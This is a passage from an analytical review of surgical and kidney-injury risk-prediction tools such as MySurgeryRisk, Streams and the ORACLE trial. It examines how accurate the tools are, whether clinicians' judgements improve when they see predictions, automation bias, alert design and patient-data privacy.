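The surgeons' accuracy did not change significantly for any complication, even blood clots, which the model predicted far better than they did. Their AUROC stayed the same to two decimal places for six of the eight complications, which suggests that they seldom revised their estimates. By contrast, *Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment* (2018), an earlier pilot, found that physicians' predictions improved after they used the system.

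A sample of 100 cases can show very little about rare complications. If clots were as common in the sample as in the full test group (5.6%), only about six patients had one, and moving one of those six from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by about 0.17. For prolonged ventilation, which was equally rare, the 95% confidence interval for the surgeons' AUROC was 0.44 to 1.00, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.00 is perfect.

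Of the eight complications compared, clots were the only one for which the model clearly beat the surgeons' first estimates (p = 0.02). If the model and the surgeons were equally good at predicting all eight, and the tests were independent, a result at least this strong would still occur by chance in about one in seven such studies.

The model's score of 0.49 for cardiovascular complications, no better than guessing, is harder to explain by chance. Its confidence interval, 0.31 to 0.67, is well below the 0.81 the model scored in the full group. The 100 cases were probably unusual in some way, and Ren and colleagues warn that the sample may not be representative. If so, the other results in the table may not apply to the hospital's patients in general either.

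Pooling the surgeons' risk estimates may also have made the surgeons look worse than they were. If one surgeon rates a fairly risky patient at 5% and another rates a similar patient at 20%, the combined ranking will contain errors even if each surgeon ranks their own patients perfectly. The model avoids this problem because it applies one scale to every patient.

The study found no difference in accuracy between the model and surgeons, but in a small sample this does not establish the paper's conclusion that the model matched surgeons' accuracy. The data better support a more modest point in the discussion, that the app is unlikely to help experienced surgeons who already predict complications accurately.

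### What surgeons and anaesthetists wanted

The Florida team later asked clinicians what would make the tool useful. For *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance*, Davidson, Ray and colleagues (2025) held 11 group or individual sessions with 16 surgeons and four anaesthetists, more than half of them still in specialist training. The participants first discussed an invented patient, a 67-year-old smoker with diabetes who needed part of his pancreas removed. They then saw a demonstration of MySurgeryRisk with mock data. It used a web prototype, not the phone app, so the findings apply more to the content of the predictions than to receiving them on a phone.

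Participants wanted above all to know what they could change. One surgeon said that a high risk was no help without knowing the reasons for it, because the point would be to delay the operation and improve the patient's condition first. Several wanted to test on screen how the risk would change if, for example, the patient stopped smoking or had better blood sugar control.

Surgeons cannot safely use MySurgeryRisk's present methods to estimate how changing a risk factor would change a patient's risk, because, as Ren and colleagues caution, the models learn associations and do not identify causes. If smokers in the hospital's records had more wound complications, switching the input from "smoker" to "non-smoker" would lower the predicted risk, but the drop would not reliably estimate the effect of quitting a month before surgery. A "what-if" button would need separate evidence about the effects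 of treatment.

The clinicians also asked for:

- a prediction of whether the patient would go home or to a rehabilitation facility
- definitions of each complication and an explanation of the risk thresholds
- a clear indication of missing or outdated data
- a record of predicted and actual complications among their own patients
- a simpler version to show to patients and families

Most clinicians thought the score would be most useful in the outpatient clinic, typically two to four weeks before surgery, when surgeon and patient decide whether and how to operate. Some surgeons make an initial decision earlier, while reading the patient's record before the visit. One anaesthetist said the model should run as soon as the patient has an appointment, because the surgeon might otherwise have to call the patient back and withdraw an offer of surgery. Others could imagine checking the score in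 the week of the operation or on the morning of surgery.

An app that opens on the day's operating list leaves little time to improve a patient's condition before surgery. By that day, the patient has usually agreed to the operation and may already be in the hospital.

Nearly every participant wanted the tool inside Epic, the hospital's record system, and saw a separate platform as a burden. A phone app could still be useful if it linked to the record, but surgeons would be less likely to open it if they had to look up the same patient twice.

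Participants' trust in the predictions depended heavily on the data behind them. They said medication lists and medical histories in Epic were often wrong or out of date, and doubted that a model could do well with them. They also said that some facts they rely on most, such as frailty and whether a patient can climb stairs, are seldom recorded in a usable form. They wanted to see which inputs the model used and how much weight each one had.

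Published evidence also mattered to participants. They used the American College of Surgeons' calculator most, and one surgeon was content to treat it as a "black box" because the papers about it were convincing. One group pointed out that MySurgeryRisk was trained only on patients who had surgery at a single institution. Its data did not include outcomes for people whom surgeons turned down, so it could not show whether a patient would do better without an operation. Regardless of this limitation, participants did not want it to recommend for or against surgery.

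These opinions were about a demonstration and came from staff at the university that built the tool, so their enthusiasm may not last. Thai's interviews with users of the CARES-ML score in Singapore revealed practical problems that a demonstration would be unlikely to show. Staff had no clear instructions on what to do about a score, and it was unclear whose job it was to act. Limited evidence on outcomes also weakened their trust.

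### Use since the 2022 study

No published study has reported routine use of the MySurgeryRisk app or its effect on patients. In 2023 the developers wrote in *Building an automated, machine learning-enabled platform* that they had not yet used the model in clinical practice and so had not sought approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. They were still pilot-testing its usability. The 67 surgeons appear to have used the app as part of a research study.

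Little had changed by April 2026. In *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*, Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues (2026) present new models built on data from 14 Florida institutions and describe plans for a pilot deployment. The pilot would measure how often clinicians open the risk reports and whether the phone app makes preoperative consultations more efficient. The team proposes to follow it with a stepped-wedge trial, in which hospitals switch the tool on one after another so that researchers can compare complication rates with and without it.

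### Streams: a controlled test of phone alerts

The best evidence on what phone messages can achieve comes from Streams, an app made by DeepMind that alerted staff at the Royal Free Hospital in London to patients with acute kidney injury. Streams detected the condition rather than forecasting it. It applied a standard National Health Service (NHS) algorithm to each new creatinine result and sent an alert if the level had already risen enough to suggest an injury. It covered patients across the hospital, not only surgical patients.

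Before Streams, doctors usually looked at blood results in batches on a desktop computer at the end of the day, and laboratory staff telephoned the ward about worrying ones. The app immediately alerted a response team made up of kidney specialists and the nurses who look after deteriorating patients. It showed the patient's past creatinine results, medical history and any life-threatening complications. The team aimed to review each case within two hours and left a treatment protocol in the patient's notes. The hospital's designers added the team and protocol because an earlier randomised trial of text-message alerts for kidney injury had found no improvement in care or outcomes.

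Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management*, studied patients who already had kidney injury when they arrived in the emergency department. They compared 18 weeks of Streams use in 2017 with a period before its launch, and also tracked Barnet General Hospital, which was in the same NHS trust but did not have Streams. Some of the authors were DeepMind employees.

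| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Kidney injury that staff failed to recognise | Fell from 12.4% to 3.3% of reviewed cases |
| Median time from alert to specialist review in the app | 11.5 minutes, with no earlier figure for comparison |
| Median time to stop or adjust drugs that harm the kidneys | Fell from 207.5 to 145 minutes |
| Recovery of kidney function by discharge | No step change after launch (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.87) |
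| Difference from Barnet in that step change | None detected (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 2.53) |

Recognition improved substantially, but this part of the study had no comparison with Barnet. The researchers counted an injury as recognised when someone wrote it in the notes. The response team's job included putting a protocol in the notes, so some of the improvement may reflect the team's paperwork rather than better awareness among the doctors in charge of the patient. The faster handling of harmful drugs is more direct evidence of a change in care, although the data cover only 71 patients.

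The weekly trend in recovery at the Royal Free improved after the app launched, but the change did not differ significantly from the one at Barnet, and it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. A study of the Royal Free alone might have credited the app with the improvement. Length of stay also fell at both hospitals.

The confidence intervals are wide enough to include either a useful benefit or harm. The team found no convincing effect on deaths, admission to intensive care or other secondary outcomes, but the study was too small to exclude one. Staff at Barnet were running their own projects on sepsis and deteriorating patients at the time, which could have hidden a difference.

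Timing may be part of the explanation. Creatinine rises some time after the kidneys are injured, and people who arrive at an emergency department with a raised level may have been ill for days. *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)*, from the same project, suggests that harm may be hard to reduce once the injury is well established. A prediction made before surgery would avoid that delay, but staff would treat many people who would never have developed the condition.

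### Interruptions and messages to the wrong person

A phone can interrupt a surgeon in the middle of an operation. A surgeon in sterile gloves cannot unlock the phone with a fingerprint, so someone else has to read the message or it has to wait. No study has measured how often MySurgeryRisk messages interrupt operations. Such interruptions seem avoidable with this app, because a score based on preoperative data is rarely too urgent to wait until the surgeon is between cases.

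Streams alerts were more urgent, and staff dealt with them in different ways. For *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)*, Connell, Black and colleagues (2019) interviewed 16 members of the response team and three other doctors. One kidney specialist checked the phone about once an hour and could sort the alerts within five minutes, but had seen colleagues try to respond to every alert immediately. Some junior staff found the extra work hard to manage, and several people complained about false alerts. During the 18 weeks, the app's 2,254 alerts at the Royal Free corresponded to 919 confirmed episodes of kidney injury, although one episode could trigger more than one alert.

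Messages can also reach a surgeon who is off duty, when whoever is on call has taken over responsibility for the patient. If the app sends a message only to the surgeon named on the operating list, the message may go unread all night, or the surgeon may read it and wrongly assume that a colleague has seen it too.

The Royal Free reduced this risk by giving the alerts to a team. Its 47 users shared six iPhones, a kidney doctor was on site around the clock, and consultants did not review alerts after midnight unless someone contacted them. Responsibility was still unclear. Some kidney doctors felt anxious about another team's patients and were unsure whether to put those patients ahead of their own. Several were uncomfortable giving unrequested opinions. MySurgeryRisk would probably avoid that last problem, since its messages go to a surgeon who already has a relationship with the patient.

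One kidney doctor who was interviewed thought the alerts helped surgical patients most, because surgeons have other priorities and may be slower to respond to a change in kidney function. If so, it may sometimes be better to send kidney warnings directly to a specialist than to the operating surgeon.

### Missing context on a small screen

A phone screen can show only part of what a clinician needs to judge a score. Participants in Davidson and colleagues' study found even the web version of MySurgeryRisk crowded, but they also wanted more explanation of its inputs and thresholds. Both concerns are reasonable, but they are hard to address together on a phone.

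In the 2017 prototype, Feng and colleagues set a different threshold for high risk for each complication: 35% for kidney injury, 6% for sepsis and 3% for blood clots. A patient with a 4% risk of clots would therefore count as high risk, while one with a 30% risk of kidney injury would count as low risk. These thresholds may be sensible for sorting patients, but a surgeon who saw only a coloured label could easily misread it. Showing the predicted risk beside the average risk for that operation would help.

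A surgeon might similarly mistake the three listed risk factors for the causes of the danger, or for a list of things to treat, when they only explain how the model calculated its prediction.

The designers of Streams had an easier task because the app dealt with one condition. They chose a small set of relevant facts, including a graph of past creatinine results. Connell and colleagues contrast this with an earlier alert system at another hospital, where clinicians often dismissed alerts because they needed to look up previous results first. But only the response team had Streams, so consultants sometimes ended up telling junior kidney doctors the blood results. One consultant said this was uncomfortable for both and worried that the juniors were missing a chance to learn.

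### Comparing surgeons with their colleagues

Ren and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the app's comparisons of surgeons for quality improvement. Surgeons may reasonably fear that managers will also use them in disciplinary or employment decisions. Neither the 2022 study nor the co-design study mentions whether clinicians were asked about this. Clinicians in the co-design sessions did want to compare predictions with their own patients' results, but a private record for that purpose is very different from a ranking that managers can see.

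Small numbers make such rankings unreliable. If two equally skilled surgeons each perform 100 operations with a true complication rate of 10%, one could easily have seven complications and the other 13 by chance. Differences between patients also make the comparison harder, because a surgeon who accepts the most difficult referrals will usually have more complications. If the hospital punished high rates, surgeons would have a reason to turn those patients away.

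When Ren and colleagues added the surgeon's identity to their models in a 2026 study, it became the most important predictor of kidney injury and the second most important for almost every other outcome. They interpret this as evidence that skill, experience and management matter, and propose directing high-risk patients to suitable surgical teams. But adding the surgeon's identity hardly improved the predictions. It mostly replaced the clinician's specialty in the ranking of predictors, so much of its apparent importance may come from the kinds of operations and patients each surgeon takes on. The analysis cannot separate the effect of these differences from that of skill.

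Streams provides limited evidence of how clinicians react when software shows them their colleagues' judgements. Team members had asked to see one another's decisions about which patients to visit. When they saw them, some were surprised by how much the decisions differed, and a few found that the information made their own decisions harder.

### Privacy on the phone and behind it

Patient details on a phone can be exposed if the owner loses it, lends it to someone or lets messages appear on the locked screen. These risks are greater on a personal phone, because the hospital has less control over its settings and other apps. MySurgeryRisk's fingerprint and PIN login protects the app, but a message that names the patient could still be read without logging in. A safer message would say only that a new score is available. The Royal Free used a small set of dedicated phones, and Streams encrypted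 data on the phone and in transit.

The Royal Free's serious privacy failure happened before any data reached a phone, when its NHS trust gave DeepMind the personal data of about 1.6 million patients to test the system. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act in doing so. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had not adequately informed patients that it would use their data in this way.

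The ICO required the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect patient confidentiality in future trials, assess the privacy risks and commission an independent audit whose results the regulator could publish. It did not impose a fine. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the agreement allowed Streams to continue using the data. The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) explains that the trust also had to make its processing comply with the newer General Data Protection Regulation.

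The ruling was against the hospital trust, although a technology company had built the app. The breach resulted from the trust's decision to share the records and its failure to tell patients, so better security on the phones would not have prevented it. Other hospitals face the same issue whenever an outside company runs their software, because an app that looks for a condition in any patient needs data on many people who will never trigger an alert.

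## Whether seeing a prediction improves clinicians' judgement

A prediction can reach the right person at the right time without changing the patient's care. Suppose an anaesthetist's screen shows an 18% risk of kidney injury for a patient whose operation has just begun. The prediction changes care only if she notices the number, believes it, combines it with what she already knows (perhaps that the patient is unusually fit or that the surgeon expects heavy bleeding), and then does something differently, such as keeping the blood pressure higher.

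Anaesthetists had to choose to open UCLA's list, so they may never have seen many of its predictions. Studies of judgement mostly avoid this problem by showing clinicians the score and asking them to estimate the risk. These studies can therefore show whether clinicians believe a score and use it well, but not whether they would have looked at it unprompted or treated the patient differently.

### The Perioperative ORACLE trial

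Perioperative ORACLE tested whether seeing a prediction improves clinicians' judgement about patients undergoing surgery at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. It was part of TECTONICS, a larger trial in which anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists followed operations from a telemedicine room. Early in an operation, one of them reviewed the patient's record and monitoring data, then rated the risk of death within 30 days and of AKI within seven days on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high".

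In the study described in *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022), software randomly assigned each review to take place with or without a web page of model predictions. The page gave a percentage for each outcome and listed the inputs that contributed most to it. It left out confidence intervals because most clinicians in focus groups said they would find them overwhelming. Study staff were available to help anyone who had trouble opening the page.

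Clinicians saw the predictions during surgery, but the models used only data from before it: age and other personal details, existing illnesses, vital signs, blood tests, physical fitness and the type of operation. In February 2022, the team retrained the models on more recent patients and added the written description of the planned procedure as an input. On past patients left out of training, the new models had AUROCs of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for AKI. The older models had scored 0.94 and 0.80 on an earlier group.

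*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports results for 5,071 patients assessed by 89 clinicians. Ninety-eight patients died and 450 developed acute kidney injury (AKI). The agreement figures in the table are weighted kappas, which measure how much two sets of ratings agree beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

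| Measure | Without predictions | With predictions | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for death | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| AUROC for AKI | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |
| Agreement with the model on death | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with the model on AKI | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |

Clinicians who saw the predictions clearly moved their judgements towards them, but did not become significantly more accurate. Fritz and colleagues concluded that the models did not improve clinicians' performance. This fairly summarises the significance tests, but the trial did not rule out a useful improvement in predicting either AKI or death. Before the trial, the researchers had set 0.07 as the smallest difference in AUROC that would matter clinically, and both confidence intervals include a gain of that size.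 The interval for death also includes an equally large loss.

### How agreement can rise without accuracy

Moving towards a model's predictions improves clinicians' accuracy only if the model is right more often than they are in the cases where they differ. Suppose a clinician and a model differ on 100 patients, and the clinician adopts the model's prediction every time. They now agree on all 100, but if the model was right about 50 and the clinician's first judgement was right about the other 50, the clinician's accuracy hasn't changed.

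A model with an AUROC of 0.90 should pass that test easily against clinicians who score 0.69, so the small gain for AKI still needs explaining. One possibility is that the models performed worse in the trial than on past patients. Fritz and colleagues planned separate analyses of patients treated before and after the retraining, which implies that some clinicians saw predictions from the older models. Those models were trained on records from 2012 to 2016, before the hospital replaced its record software.

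The patients may also have been harder to rank by risk. The paper's percentages imply that the AKI analysis covered only about 4,050 of them. The protocol excluded patients who had no recorded outcome or were already on dialysis. If many of the excluded patients were healthy people who had no blood test after surgery, the analysis left out some of the patients who were easiest to rank.

The answer scale also discards information. A model can separate a 3% risk from a 6% risk, but a clinician with five labels may call both "low". When two patients get the same label, the pair counts as half right in the AUROC, even if the clinician thought one was at higher risk. Both groups used the same scale, so it did not favour either, but it limited how much of the model's detail the results could reflect.

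### Clearer gains in replayed cases

Clinicians improved more clearly when they judged past cases on a screen. Palla, Hyland and colleagues (2022), in *Intraoperative prediction of postanaesthesia care unit hypotension*, studied low blood pressure in the recovery room. Their model used preoperative and intraoperative data to predict it as the patient left the operating room. The model had an AUROC of 0.82 on the 17,029 most recent operations in the dataset, which the team had kept out of training.

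Nine experienced anaesthetists from the University of Washington then worked through the same 192 operations, using a display that resembled an ordinary anaesthetic record. For each operation they estimated the probability of low blood pressure, saw the model's score and the five inputs that contributed most to it, and estimated again. Their AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.74 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.03 to 0.11). The model alone still did significantly better than the anaesthetists did with its help. Most of their revisions were small, and on average they raised their estimates by only 2.5 percentage points.

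The anaesthetists would have done better on this narrow task if they had copied the score. Palla and colleagues reasonably decline to conclude that models should replace clinicians' predictions, partly because the anaesthetists could not examine the patients or read the written notes.

The earlier pilot of MySurgeryRisk, *Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment*, used a similar method with preoperative data only. Twenty intensive care physicians at the University of Florida each estimated the risk of death and five complications for eight to ten of 150 past cases, before and after seeing the algorithm's scores. Their first estimates had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69, so for at least one outcome they did no better than guessing. The algorithm's highest AUROC was 0.85. Its lowest was either 0.73 or 0.64, as the abstract and the results section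 give different figures.

After the physicians saw the scores, their AUROCs rose by 2% to 5% for every outcome except death, but the change was statistically significant only for cardiovascular complications. Net reclassification, which compares how many patients the physicians moved into the correct risk group with how many they moved into the wrong one, improved significantly for kidney injury (12.4%) and long intensive care stays (16%).

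The pilot's claim of a significant improvement therefore rests on different measures for different complications. Six outcomes and two measures gave up to 12 chances of finding a significant improvement, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from the abstract. The cardiovascular result is particularly odd because it was the only outcome for which the algorithm was not significantly better than the physicians to begin with.

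These findings conflict with ORACLE less than they seem to. The gain was 0.067 in the recovery-room study and 0.046 for AKI in ORACLE, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Much of the difference between the studies is in their precision. Having nine people judge the same 192 cases twice gives a far more sensitive comparison than using two groups of different patients, few of whom have the outcome.

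### Why live work may differ

Researchers usually choose replayed cases so that complications are common. A third of the recovery-room cases had low blood pressure, against 12% of the hospital's patients, and 16% of the patients in the Florida pilot died, against 2.2% in ORACLE. This gives researchers more events to analyse, but clinicians who see a complication in every third case may take a high score more seriously than they would in practice, where complications are rarer. The anaesthetists in the recovery-room study had also been told that the rate was 12%, which could have distorted their estimates.

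Clinicians assessing a case on a screen also have less information than they would with the patient in front of them. An anaesthetist on duty can see how breathless someone is, talk to the surgeon and notice that a drug worked less well than expected. Without those clues, clinicians' first estimates are less accurate, so the model's prediction can improve them more. Palla and colleagues think their study probably underestimated how well anaesthetists predict low blood pressure in practice.

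Attention also differs, because the Florida physicians sat in one-to-one sessions with a laptop and had nothing else to do. Asking participants for a second estimate straight after showing them a score may also suggest that their first one needs changing. This effect cannot be strong everywhere, since the surgeons in Ren and colleagues' 100-case comparison also gave estimates before and after seeing a score, and their accuracy hardly changed.

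ORACLE falls between a replayed case and bedside care. The clinicians rated risk for patients who were in surgery at the time, but they did so from another room and their ratings did not directly determine treatment. An anaesthetist at the bedside would know more about the patient and have less time to study a display.

### Why clinicians improved so little

One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate. Palla and colleagues warn that making clinicians commit to a number before they see the score may cause this, and the small revisions in their study are consistent with it. Committing to a number cannot explain the ORACLE result, because clinicians there saw the predictions before recording any rating, though they may already have formed an impression from the record. The recovery-room study and the Florida pilot did require a first estimate but found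 more improvement than ORACLE, so anchoring seems to have reduced the gains without eliminating them.

In the Florida pilot, physicians who scored as intuitive thinkers on a short reasoning test changed their estimates less than those who scored as reflective. This may mean that some people anchor more than others, but only about three of the 20 physicians fell into each group, so the difference may well be due to chance.

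Distrust is a weaker explanation for ORACLE's results, because clinicians who distrusted the models would not have moved their judgements so far towards the models' predictions. Distrust matters more when a clinician and the model disagree about an individual patient. The anaesthetists in the recovery-room study doubted the model when its score and reasons did not match their own judgement, yet they said it would be most valuable when it identified a danger they had missed. Clinicians are therefore most likely to dismiss a score in the cases where it could be most useful.

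*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports that trust can also fall after a visible error, even when a system is performing as well as expected. This is especially likely with risk scores. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 5% risk of death and five die, its estimate was accurate for the group, but the doctor who looked after one of the five may remember it as a failure.

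A model may also add little because the clinician has already reached the same view from the same record. *Integrating machine learning predictions for perioperative risk* found that clinicians' own risk rankings largely agreed with estimates that drew on a model. In ORACLE, clinicians who had not seen the predictions also agreed fairly well with the models, more so for death (0.62) than for AKI (0.54). The gain was larger for AKI, as expected if predictions help most where clinicians would otherwise disagree with them.

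However, physicians and an algorithm can reach different judgements from the same data. The Florida researchers wrote the physicians' case summaries from the records that the algorithm used, and the algorithm still outperformed the physicians on most outcomes, so it evidently used the shared information better. In ordinary practice, clinicians also have information that the model lacks, which may make up some of the difference.

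The small number of deaths is enough to explain the result for that outcome. If the 98 deaths were split evenly, each group had 49, and moving one of those patients from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the group's AUROC by about 0.02, which is more than the 0.013 difference between the groups. Fritz and colleagues had calculated that 4,500 patients would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a rise in AUROC from 0.84 to 0.91. They assumed that clinicians who saw the predictions would become as accurate as the models, which did not happen.

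With 450 cases of AKI, chance is less able to explain the result. The predictions most likely helped somewhat, but by less than the 0.07 the researchers were looking for, either because the live models were less accurate than the held-out data had suggested or because clinicians sometimes followed the predictions when they shouldn't have.

### Following a wrong prediction

Clinicians show automation bias when they accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. An average like ORACLE's can hide this bias, because better judgements when the model is right may offset worse ones when it is wrong.

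The clearest experimental figures come from breast imaging. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

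More recent experiments in other fields had similar results. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, participants were mostly nurses. They reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, which the same paper cites as a contrast, 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice. Specialists may be less easily misled on familiar tasks, although the mammography results show that expertise does not protect them fully.

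Telling clinicians to be more sceptical would not solve the problem. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested simulated advice on ear infections that was right 86% of the time. The advice made participants more accurate overall, but medical students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely both to follow it when it was wrong and to ignore it when it was right. They had trouble telling good advice from bad, so a general warning could have made them reject more of both. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the wider literature, also found that clinicians often could not distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

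These experiments apply only partly to surgical risk. In the experiments, researchers know the correct diagnosis for a mammogram or an ear infection, so they can make the advice plainly wrong. A predicted 10% risk of sepsis is wrong if far more or far fewer than 10% of similar patients develop it, which a clinician cannot tell from one patient's outcome. A faulty risk score is therefore harder to catch than a faulty diagnosis. However, clinicians may find a percentage easier to adjust because it is less directive than a diagnosis.

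A prediction that is too high or too low could harm a surgical patient. Fritz and colleagues recognised that a falsely low score might make the telemedicine clinicians less attentive to a patient in danger. They considered this risk acceptable because the team in the operating room would still provide normal care. A ward that used low scores to justify fewer checks would not have a second team providing normal care.

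A falsely high score could deprive a patient of an operation. In *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, clinicians who tried a model in simulated team meetings about bowel cancer worried that colleagues would become too anxious to offer surgery to people with high scores. One of them also expected to question the model less after using it every day. Short experiments cannot test whether this happens, because participants see the software for only an hour or two and know that someone is studying their answers.

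### Whether it helps to show the reasons

Most of these displays showed reasons along with the score. A common method uses Shapley values, which show how much each of the model's inputs contributed to the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average predicted risk. If the average risk of AKI is 10% and a patient's is 18%, the display might show that a raised creatinine level added five percentage points, the type of operation added four and the patient's age subtracted one. For some models the contributions are added up on a different scale, but the principle is the same.

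*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey of acute care staff in which 79% agreed that understanding how an AI system produces its output increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that such systems are reliable and accurate. More trust is an improvement only if the score is accurate. The review of AI-assisted decisions found that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

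The surgical studies do not show whether the reasons themselves helped, because ORACLE's web page, the recovery-room display and the Florida pilot all showed the score and the reasons together, and none of the three studies had a group that saw the score alone. Interviews from the recovery-room study suggest that a short list of inputs is least useful when a clinician most needs it. One anaesthetist whose estimate differed from the model's looked at the list and still could not tell which estimate was wrong.

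That difficulty is understandable. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models in cardiac surgery, notes that such explanations only approximate what the model does and can change with the method that produces them. They also do not identify causes, and neither do the risk factors in the MySurgeryRisk app.

Clinicians may also give a model's explanations little attention. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, participants estimated the age of a pregnancy from scans, first with a model's prediction and then with an explanation as well. They took 17.2 seconds per image without the explanation and 19.6 seconds with it, a difference that was not significant. The explanation may have been quick to absorb, or they may have barely looked at it. By the end of the study, their average agreement that they would be comfortable using such models in their own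 practice had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

Other formats might work better. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* showed heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three kinds of explanation in a prototype warning system for heart failure: Shapley values, short rules, and examples of what would have to be different for the prediction to change. Participants liked Shapley values best but found no single format sufficient, and preferred a brief explanation with more detail available on request. The explanations they preferred may not be the ones that would make them more accurate.

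Showing the reasons for a prediction is probably most useful for exposing mistakes in the data, such as a creatinine result in the wrong units. Any anaesthetist who saw "creatinine 90 mg/dl" listed as the main reason for a high risk of AKI would spot the error at once, because nobody has a level that high. If the display listed only "creatinine", the reason would seem sensible and might make the false score more convincing.

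## How alerts succeed or fail in clinical work

Many hospitals display a risk score and also notify a clinician whenever it crosses a threshold. The threshold determines how many alerts staff receive and how many are false, which affects how long staff keep taking alerts seriously.

### How many flags are false

One realistic example is UCLA's model, which predicts death in hospital using only data from before surgery. While the model was live, about 18 in every 1,000 surgical inpatients died. Wingert and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75. Among 1,000 inpatients, the model would therefore flag about 15 of the 18 who die and about 246 of the 982 who survive, so roughly one flag in 17 would be right.

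These figures apply to the statistically optimal threshold. UCLA used a slightly higher one in live operation, for which the paper gives no sensitivity or specificity. The threshold is optimal only in that it maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. In this group, one percentage point of sensitivity equals 0.18 deaths and one percentage point of specificity equals 9.8 survivors, so the method gives flagging one more patient who dies the same weight as avoiding about 55 false flags. That ratio depends only on the death rate, not on how long a flag takes to check or whether anyone can help the patient.

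The table compares UCLA's model with the ASA class at its own optimal cut-off and with a stricter threshold. The figures in the last row are invented, but plausible for a model of this accuracy.

| Rule for flagging | Flags per 1,000 patients | Deaths flagged | Deaths missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA model, optimal threshold | 261 | 15 | 3 | 1 in 17 |
| ASA class, optimal cut-off | 172 | 12 | 6 | 1 in 14 |
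| Invented stricter threshold (sensitivity 60%, specificity 90%) | 109 | 11 | 7 | 1 in 10 |

The ASA class is a different score, so its row can't be used to judge how UCLA's model would perform at a higher threshold. The invented threshold gives staff 148 fewer false flags per 1,000 patients but misses four more deaths.

A rate of one correct flag in 17 can be acceptable. If a clinician needs five minutes to review each flag, finding one patient who would die takes about an hour and a half. The time would be well spent if the reviews prevented even a modest share of those deaths. Even a far more accurate alert would waste clinicians' time if they could do nothing for the patients it flagged.

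Clinicians may still find the alerts discouraging. For someone who receives one flag a day, there is about a one in three chance that 17 flagged patients in a row will all survive. When a flagged patient dies, it may be days later on another ward, and the person who reviewed the flag may never hear about it.

### Choices in designing an alert

A passive display is easy to ignore. The few anaesthetists who answered the survey about UCLA's list reported acting on only about one in seven of the cases they evaluated. More people will see an interruptive alert, but it may appear while they are busy with something else.

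*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes an interruptive design in unusual detail. The researchers tested a pop-up at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. It appeared when a clinician opened the record of a patient whose creatinine had risen enough to indicate acute kidney injury. A doctor who had opened the record to prescribe a painkiller would see the kidney warning first.

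The pop-up went to everyone authorized to write orders for the patient, including doctors in training, senior doctors, nurse practitioners and physician's assistants. A typical patient's alerts reached seven people. Nurses and pharmacists did not receive them, although Wilson and colleagues think they might have benefited. A pharmacist, for example, is well placed to notice a drug that harms the kidneys.

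The alert returned each time a clinician opened the record while the patient still met the criteria. Clicking to agree or disagree that the patient had AKI silenced it for 48 hours, but only for that clinician. The system generated 226,316 alerts for 6,030 patients, or about 38 each. That count includes alerts in the comparison group, which clinicians never saw and so could not silence. The number shown per patient was therefore probably lower.

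Clicking on a pop-up alert does not make anyone responsible for looking after the patient's kidneys. When seven people receive the same warning, each may reasonably assume that another has acted on it, a problem called diffusion of responsibility. Repeating the alert to all seven does little to prevent this. A hospital could instead name one person who must respond, and contact a second if the first does not reply in time. The Royal Free's response team for Streams was a version of this.

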